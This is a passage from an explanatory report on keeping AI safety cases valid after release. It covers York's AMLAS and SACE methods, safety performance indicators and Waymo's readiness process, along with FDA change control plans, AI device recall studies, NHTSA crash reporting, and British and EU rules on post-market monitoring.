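Engineers then review the rest of the safety case. The braking tests remain valid because they begin when the car recognises a closure. The results with cones also remain valid as long as the software stays the same. The engineers need new evidence about thin posts, which again requires about 3,000 approaches in which the car never enters the closure. They could run many of these in a simulator that reproduces how the posts appear in the car's sensor data. If they retrain the recognition network, they also have to repeat the tests with cones, because the new network may recognise cones less reliably than the old one.

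At the hospital, the share of scores without a recent lactate result rises to 24% in the week after the laboratory moves to another site. The model treats a missing result as normal, so some of its scores are too low. Staff can estimate the effect before new diagnoses are available by rerunning the model on last year's records, with every laboratory result delayed by the extra travel time. If the alert then flags only 68% of sepsis patients in time, the claim is false under the new conditions, and the alert would miss 12 more of every 100 such patients than it did in the study.

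The evidence that early antibiotics help these patients is unaffected, since it does not depend on where the laboratory is. The remedy determines what other evidence the hospital has to renew. A faster courier would make the original assumption true again, so the old study would again support the claim. Lowering the alert's threshold would find more cases but also create more false alarms, so the hospital would need new evidence that nurses can respond to every alert. A retrained model would need a new study and a period in silent mode. Restoring the old conditions, where possible, therefore often requires the least new evidence.

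### AMLAS, SACE and the BIG argument

Researchers at the University of York have published several methods for building cases with these links. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which produces the case for a single machine learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the wider system and its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a section of argument and the documents that support it.

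The main example is a stop sign detector. Engineers add fog to test images until the detector fails its safety requirement, then argue that thicker fog will not occur in normal operation. That argument depends on the local weather, so it belongs in what AMLAS calls the deployment assumptions log. The log also covers hardware and supporting software. A car's computer may need a compressed version of the detector, which can be less accurate, so engineers repeat the verification on that computer.

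AMLAS includes two kinds of monitoring after release. Online monitoring compares the component's performance with its requirements. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make the requirements themselves inadequate. Paterson and colleagues describe software for diagnosing prostate cancer that is already in clinical use. Deployment revealed a hazard that the developers had not listed: the software correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. Such cases would have counted as successes under a measure of diagnostic accuracy. The discovery led the team to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis.

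Other teams have applied AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians, a satellite that detects wildfires, and AI Clinician. For AI Clinician, the hardest part was defining unsafe treatment, which required clinicians, developers and safety engineers to work together. The wildfire team completed every stage. One of its requirements, which Habli and colleagues reproduce, is that the satellite must raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. If the existing service improves, a limit based on that average will be too lenient, even though the satellite has not changed.

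*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system in which such a component works. It divides the safety argument into one claim about operation within the defined conditions and another about operation outside them. For the second claim, developers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and keeps the risk low while outside. A car that reached deep water would need this argument even if its ODD excluded floods. SACE's top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but its eight stages cover only work done before release, so operators need another method for handling later changes.

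In the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, Habli and colleagues place the arguments about the system and its AI models under an ethical argument. The ethical argument includes a claim that benefits and risks are fairly distributed, and that no group bears risk without any benefit. Road workers come close to bearing risk without benefit when robotaxis enter closed lanes. The fairness claim in a safety case could therefore fail after robotaxis expand onto freeways, even if total injuries fell. Habli and colleagues illustrate the argument with examples from several fields, including the wildfire satellite and a robot that helps people to dress, but do not test the complete argument on one deployed system.

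### Transfer assurance

Under AMLAS, a developer who retrains a model would have to repeat all six stages, because the result is a new model. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose repeating only the stages that the change affects. They took the idea from transfer learning, in which developers keep most layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest.

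While writing the original safety case, developers create a monitor for each assumption whose failure would undermine the argument. When a monitor raises an alarm, people who understand the case assess what the change affects. They may restrict the system's use without changing the model. If they retrain the model, they repeat the relevant parts of AMLAS and update the monitors to match the new case.

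In one example, a classifier recognises one type of object with 87% accuracy, and the safety case assumes that the system meets such an object once every 10 hours. The classifier therefore makes an error about once every 77 hours. If the objects become five times as common, it makes one about every 15 hours, even though its accuracy has not changed. A monitor can detect the increase by counting how often the classifier reports the object, without anyone checking the individual answers. Context can also reveal errors. A 30 mph sign is unlikely on a British motorway, so if a car detects one while its GPS places it on a motorway, the detection is probably false.

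Picardi and colleagues present this as a concept and acknowledge that they have no method yet for assuring part of a model that learns in steps, and no guidance on whether to collect data, relabel it or narrow the system's use. Keeping some layers fixed does not guarantee that behaviour stays the same, because the retrained layers can use the same features differently. It is safer to keep the old requirements and data quality checks, and to rerun every old test on the new model. Collecting and labelling test data usually costs far more than rerunning the tests, so this approach would still preserve much of the saving.

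### ISO/PAS 8800 and Waymo's releases

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, developers have to specify, check and maintain data much as they do software. The specification also calls for them to monitor the AI in the field and manage updates. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026), it presents the safety argument as work that continues throughout the system's life, and includes a warning that operating conditions can affect whether the argument remains valid. In the thin-post example, a developer would have to collect new pictures and also revise the requirement for what the training and test pictures must show.

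*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo decided whether its system was ready for a new software version, a new vehicle or an expansion of the operational design domain (ODD). The company set performance criteria before each change and, if the system was not ready, delayed the change until it had dealt with the critical problems. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one part of the evidence. Waymo ran each candidate version through simulated scenarios chosen for the ODD, estimated collisions and serious injuries in each, and compared the totals with its acceptance criteria.

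Crash data provide a later check on those decisions, but a slow one. Waymo averages 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and drives 4 million miles a week, so it should expect about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. An alarm set at 20 injury crashes would go off falsely in less than 1% of four-week periods. If a new version doubled the injury rate, there would be only a 65% chance of the alarm going off in the first four weeks, and the version would have caused about 11 extra injury crashes by then.

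Such an increase would refute the claim that each version is at least as safe as the one before, but not the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers, because a rate of 1.34 injury crashes per million miles would still be well below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. If a company used its crash data to test only the comparison with human drivers, its cars could become much more dangerous without breaching a threshold.

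### Tools and proposals for continuous updating

Herd and Heinemann have tested a way to turn SPI results into a running measure of confidence in a claim. They describe each claim by belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

One example is a detector of construction cones. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives belief b = 0.956, disbelief d = 0.043 and uncertainty u = 0.001. The uncertainty is then increased to allow for doubts about the test data. In operation, the safety performance indicator (SPI) covers ten camera frames at a time, and a frame counts against the claim if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones.

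Suppose that four of ten new frames count against the claim. Adding the ten frames to the original totals would lower belief, b, only from 0.956 to 0.954, because ten is small compared with 2,440 cones. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from the new frames, here 4/12, or 0.33. If the penalty moves exactly that share, b falls to about 0.64. It then recovers slowly as good frames accumulate.

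The method behaved as intended in a driving simulator, where the position of every cone is known. On a real road, nobody would know how many cones the detector had missed, so the operator would need a different indicator. A b value of 0.956 is close to the share of cones found, but it is easy to misread as the probability that the detector is good enough. From 2,440 cones, an engineer could be almost certain that the detector finds more than 90% of similar cones but fewer than 99%.

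Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system has a required property. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a plug-in that automatically repeats this analysis whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of properties, then rewrites the matching part of the safety argument.

One demonstration models an imaginary robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. Each move has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone, so its chance of avoiding such zones over all four moves is 0.99⁴ = 96.1%. If records from a real store put the chance at 3% per move, the result would fall to 0.97⁴ = 88.5%, and the plug-in could carry the new figure into the safety argument. But the proof holds only for the model, and cannot show that 1% was the right figure for the building.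 The monitors that would check such assumptions in operation, and the process for handling later changes, are still proposals.

For automated vehicles, Loba and colleagues propose a life cycle that specifies what to do after an SPI breaches its threshold. The developer first looks for the root cause, and may then recalibrate the assumptions and threshold, change the structure of the argument, or correct the general template behind the argument so that later projects benefit too. Their example is an automated truck that drives between depots and must stop safely in heavy snow. One SPI is how often the truck fails to recognise such snow. A breach might require only a new threshold, or it could require better sensors or a narrower ODD, along with a revised argument. Loba and colleagues derived the process from published requirements and expert opinion, and have so far illustrated it only with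 this small example.

All these approaches depend on the operator knowing when the system itself has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that suppliers of language models may update them without the knowledge of the companies that build on them. A hospital that uses such a model could require a fixed version in its contract, or run the same test cases every day to detect changes.

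Even a fully updated safety case leaves some uncertainty about how much confidence its claims deserve. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) discusses work by Burton and Herd on this assurance uncertainty and argues that it can be expressed as residual risk. As with a replaced system, a small chance that the argument is wrong can account for much of the expected harm. Better evidence for the argument could then reduce the expected harm as much as a safer car would, provided the operator acts on it.

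### Criticisms of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Loba and colleagues add that a team that gathers its evidence first tends to build the argument around whatever it has, a bias that has contributed to serious incidents in aviation and elsewhere. Habli and colleagues warn that a safety case can become mere paperwork, citing the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

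Two remedies are to write the safety argument before collecting the evidence and to have people argue against it. Herd and Heinemann describe a method by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which engineers ask what could prove each claim wrong in operation, then use the answers to decide what to monitor. Setting thresholds in advance also makes it harder to explain away bad results, but the life cycle Loba and colleagues propose lets developers recalibrate a threshold after a breach. An operator with 31 late recognitions could raise its limit to 35 and resume freeway driving without learning anything about thin posts. Developers should therefore derive thresholds from the acceptable risk, and someone outside the project should approve any change.

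SPIs can also warn only of failures that someone thought to measure. No indicator for diagnostic accuracy would have revealed the under-marked prostate tissue, and a count of collisions would not have revealed that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. Lagging indicators provide partial protection because they record a crash whatever its cause, but they do so only after the harm has occurred. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* also proposes "meta-SPIs", which measure whether the SPIs themselves are adequate. For example, a meta-SPI could track the share of incidents that no leading indicator predicted. If eight of ten incidents came without warning, the operator would need better indicators, even if no existing indicator had crossed its threshold.

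Keeping a safety case up to date takes a lot of work. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a review that found safety case maintenance is mostly manual and prone to error, and that analyses of a change tend to mark too much of the case as affected. False alarms add to the work. If a hospital had 30 models with ten indicators each, and every indicator had a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, it would have about three needless investigations a week. Suppliers could maintain the parts of the case that are the same everywhere, and each hospital could check its own assumptions about patients, laboratories and staff. Models whose failure would do little harm could also have fewer indicators.

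The most serious criticism is that nobody has shown that safety cases reduce harm, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Applications of AMLAS show that teams can follow the method and that it can help them deal with a hazard they had overlooked, but none compares injuries with and without it. Waymo's low crash rate does not show that safety cases reduce harm either, since the company also differs from other operators in its technology, testing and choice of cities.

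In most industries, accidents are too rare to compare accident rates with and without safety cases. Safety cases were also often introduced after a disaster alongside other reforms, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Hospitals are easier to study because their models fail more often. Researchers could introduce dynamic safety cases at a group of hospitals in random order and compare how long faulty models stayed in use before and after. They could also delay the laboratory results fed to silent copies of the models, which would not affect patients, and measure how quickly staff at each hospital noticed the fault and identified the safety claims it undermined.

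## What regulators require after approval

A company can choose to keep its safety case up to date, but the law sets the minimum it must do once its product is in use. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union all collect evidence after release, mostly reports of things that have gone wrong. Only some of the rules require anyone to check whether the original safety claim is still true.

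| Rules | Before release | After release | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The regulator reviews most AI devices | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | In force |
| US driverless cars | Makers certify their own vehicles, and some states require permits | Companies report crashes and recall defective vehicles | In force |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The government authorises each type of vehicle | The government monitors how the vehicles perform | Passed in 2024, with full implementation planned for late 2027 |
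| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, sometimes with an outside body, checks that the system meets the rules | The provider collects data on performance | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU medical-device rules | An outside body certifies all but the lowest-risk devices | Makers track indicators against thresholds and report serious incidents | In force |

### Planned updates to medical devices

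In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement discourages makers from retraining AI models. A predetermined change control plan removes this obstacle by letting the FDA review planned changes together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application.

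FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether it will be the same at every hospital.
- The modification protocol describes the data, the retraining, the tests and how the maker will inform users. It sets the criteria for passing each test in advance.
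- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025. It is not binding, but a maker can use a plan only after the FDA has authorised it.

One of the FDA's invented examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity doesn't fall by more than a set margin. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker tests the old and new versions on the same episodes of instability. If both versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 6% of episodes, the maker needs about 520 episodes for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 3 points. If the new version passes this test and has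 significantly fewer false alarms, the maker can release it without asking the FDA.

If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this, it has to submit a new application, because the plan includes no test of such predictions. A planned update can also fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software for a particular group of patients, as planned, but needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

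The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original device and the most recent version. If a manufacturer compared each version only with the one before it, five updates that each lowered sensitivity by 2 percentage points could all pass, though together they would lower it from 90% to 80%.

Other countries are adopting similar plans, but unevenly. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, an international forum of medical device regulators, limits the plans to changes within the device's original intended use. It warns that some countries may not accept such plans, so a maker could install an update in one country while waiting for permission in another.

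### A changed hospital around an unchanged model

A change control plan authorises changes to the device but does not cover changes in the hospital that uses it. If a laboratory moves and the results used by a sepsis alert arrive later, the alert's maker has no update to test and may not know about the move.

The FDA's guidance addresses this problem only indirectly. In a change control plan, a maker can specify that data drift will trigger retraining and can include a plan for monitoring the device in use. But change control plans are optional, and a maker does not violate its plan by deciding against a planned change. Retraining may also be the wrong remedy, for example if a faster courier would solve the problem.

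Plans can help with lasting differences between hospitals. The FDA allows local adaptations, in which a maker updates the model differently at different sites, if the plan describes the local conditions that justify them. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the software only at the hospitals where the change applies. Someone still has to discover that a hospital's conditions have changed, and the plan does not require the hospital to do this.

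### The FDA's work on real-world performance

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA notes that changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure can all make an AI device perform worse. It adds that makers mostly evaluate their devices on past records or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. The FDA asked which measures hospitals and companies use, where they get their data, what triggers a closer investigation, and how users affect performance over time. It was particularly interested in methods already in use on a large scale. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025, and the request proposed no new rules.

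By the end of 2026, the FDA had not introduced a general requirement to measure performance in use. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that one of the agency's priorities for the following 12 months is to finish guidance, in draft since January 2025, on managing AI devices throughout their lives.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which can give different answers to the same input. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this monitoring might have to include the general-purpose model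 a company has built its device on.

The most practical step is an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in American hospitals, which ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced on December 3, 2026. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, publish the results in an online tool and test some devices itself. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so if the 12 months begin after that, the full results will not be available before the spring of 2028. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, but the project will cover only those in use at the participating hospitals. Unlike reports of faults, however, it could measure how devices perform when nobody has noticed a problem.

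### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls provide some evidence of how often devices fail after release. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024. Nearly all such devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not have to run a prospective trial in people.

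Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them several times, for a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) happened within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

The 43.4% is a share of recall events, not of devices. The share of devices with no recall was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three years and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

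This pattern suggests that many of the faults were present at release, when the evidence was new. It is not good evidence that devices become safer with age or that old evidence remains valid, because a maker may never find out that its model has gradually become less accurate at a few hospitals, and a recall would then be unlikely.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of other devices (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and FDA clearance date. Clinical validation may have caught faults before release. But the study was observational, and devices without validation may have differed in other ways that the adjustment missed. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Such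 companies may also sell more devices, so more customers notice faults.

A later study found a weaker link between validation and recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which their makers had recalled. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to have a recall as devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are compatible with no link, or with one as strong as Lee and colleagues found. The statistical method pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

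The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers, which come from public FDA records. Those records leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a company that quietly fixes its model would look safer in such a study than one that reports the same fault.

### Crash reports and software recalls

American car makers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve a driverless car before it goes on the road. The regulator depends on what companies report afterwards. Its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires them to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order also covers Level 2 driver assistance, which controls steering and speed while a human supervises. Since June 2025, companies have had five days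 to report the most serious crashes. They must report less serious crashes involving automated cars monthly.

The order gives NHTSA early notice of a possible defect, but Lin and colleagues point out that the first reports may be incomplete or unverified. Some companies also learn more about their crashes than others. A robotaxi operator has data from every car, whereas a company that sells cars to the public may not hear about a crash. Several companies can report the same crash, so researchers have to remove duplicates before counting.

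Manufacturers have five working days to notify NHTSA of a safety defect and must fix it free of charge. A robotaxi company may finish updating its software before the recall becomes public. The recall creates a public record of the fault, the number of vehicles and the remedy. The manufacturer does not have to prove to NHTSA beforehand that the remedy works, but NHTSA can investigate if the hazard returns, as it did with Waymo's cars and stopped school buses.

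Crashes and defects trigger these rules. If a city changes its road markings, an operator has no federal duty to show that its earlier tests still apply, unless the change reveals a defect.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval before use with a continuing check. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances it may do so, much like an ODD. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. It commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information that the government needs.

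Section 2 of the Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads are safer with the vehicles than without them. Under section 38, the government must monitor the vehicles' performance and assess whether it is consistent with the principles. It can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Special inspectors can also investigate incidents to learn how to prevent similar ones, without deciding who was to blame.

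The section 38 duty comes closer to testing a safety claim than the American rules do, because the government has to compare performance with a standard even if nobody reports a defect. That comparison will be hard to make, because crash statistics do not show how often careful and competent drivers crash.

The system is also untested. In June 2025, the government announced it would fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027, and that small pilots of driverless taxis and buses could start in spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

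### The EU AI Act and the medical-device rules

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must use this data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. But the provider writes the monitoring plan, and much of the data has to come from the organisations that use the system.

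Article 26 requires those organisations to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report risks and suspend use if necessary. Where they control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A hospital whose laboratory results start arriving late could therefore have a legal reason to act, even though the model has not changed. The Act also has an equivalent of the American change control plan for systems that continue to learn. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and the initial assessment covered it.

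Most of this does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 does not apply directly to driverless cars, which come under the EU's separate vehicle approval rules.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires makers of medical devices, including medical AI, to gather data on safety and performance throughout a device's life. Their surveillance plans must include suitable indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. This resembles the use of safety performance indicators under UL 4600. Makers must update their safety reports at least every two years for medium-risk devices and every year for higher-risk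 ones. They generally have to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died.

The regulation also requires makers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, so they have to know roughly how often such incidents normally occur. It does not require them to retest accuracy at every hospital. A maker could comply by using a study that pools data from many hospitals and still miss a decline in accuracy at one of them.

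### Reporting events and testing a claim

An event report shows that something happened, but a safety claim is usually about how often it happens. Testing the claim therefore also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or patients scored. If a fleet's crash reports double from 100 to 200 a year while its mileage triples from 50 million to 150 million, its crash rate falls by a third, from 2.0 to 1.3 per million miles. The Standing General Order does not supply the mileage needed to calculate this rate.

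Reported events may also be a poor measure of safety. Companies testing automated cars in California had to report how often their systems disengaged. Lin and colleagues note that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles never intended these figures for comparing companies, which chose different routes and conditions. A company could have few disengagements because its system was good or because it tested on easy streets. California has since expanded its reporting rules, which also makes it harder to compare years.

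Medical harm is harder to count than crashes because it often looks like ordinary illness. If a hospital has 500 sepsis patients a year and an alert flags 80% of them in time, the alert misses 100. If laboratory results start arriving late and the share falls to 68%, it misses 160. Each missed case looks like a difficult diagnosis, so staff might report only one in 50 as a possible software fault. Reports would then rise from two a year to about three, which nobody would notice. If the hospital instead reviewed the records of 200 sepsis patients, it would find about 64 missed cases, compared with the 40 expected at the original rate. Chance would normally change the count by only about six, so the decline would be obvious.

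In August 2026, ECRI (2026) warned that the United States has no central system for tracking how often healthcare AI tools give wrong answers or how often those answers reach patients. It surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may not be representative, so these figures are not error rates. But 35% did not know whether they had seen a wrong output, and people who are unsure whether an error occurred are unlikely to report it.

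Reviewers can find missed sepsis in records within weeks, but cancers missed at breast screening may take years to appear. Regulators therefore also need leading indicators, such as the share of laboratory results that arrive late.

Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", in which an institution would start by stating the claim it relies on, then set out the evidence for it, the limits of its use, and what should happen if the evidence fails. The institution might then have to narrow the use, collect more evidence or withdraw the claim, and might also have to reconsider past decisions. For the sepsis alert, staff would go back to recent patients whose scores were too low, because a software update protects only future patients.

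### The case for lighter and stricter rules

Regulation can harm patients by delaying improvements. Suppose an update would raise the share of sepsis patients flagged in time from 75% to 80%, at hospitals that treat 20,000 such patients a year. Each month of delay would mean about 83 more missed cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, who would bear much of the cost of regulation, but its concern about delay is legitimate.

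Local testing would also be expensive. Testing each of the 1,600 authorised devices at just ten hospitals would take 16,000 studies a year. Small hospitals might stop using helpful software because they could not afford to test it. A change control plan is a good compromise for updates, because the regulator checks the method once and the maker repeats the tests.

The argument for stricter rules is that makers and hospitals have little reason to look for failures that nobody else can see. A maker that finds a decline may lose sales, and many hospitals do not test their models at all. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective studies, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Under the second option, makers would have to renew ageing evidence to keep selling their devices. But no fixed period would catch every change promptly, since a laboratory can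 move the day after a renewal. Patients could also lose a useful device because its maker was late with a study.

The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before approval strengthens the case for mandatory monitoring. If a device reaches patients with weaker evidence, the regulator needs a reliable way to find out if it does not work and the power to act quickly. The United States has no such system for most AI devices, and will not have one until ECRI's project or something similar produces results.

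Some stricter rules would be easy to follow. NHTSA could require operators to report mileage by city, road type and software version, which they could compile from their own logs. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for every fleet, including those that publish no mileage today. Device makers would find it harder to supply the equivalent figures, because hospitals hold the records of later diagnoses needed to check a model's predictions.
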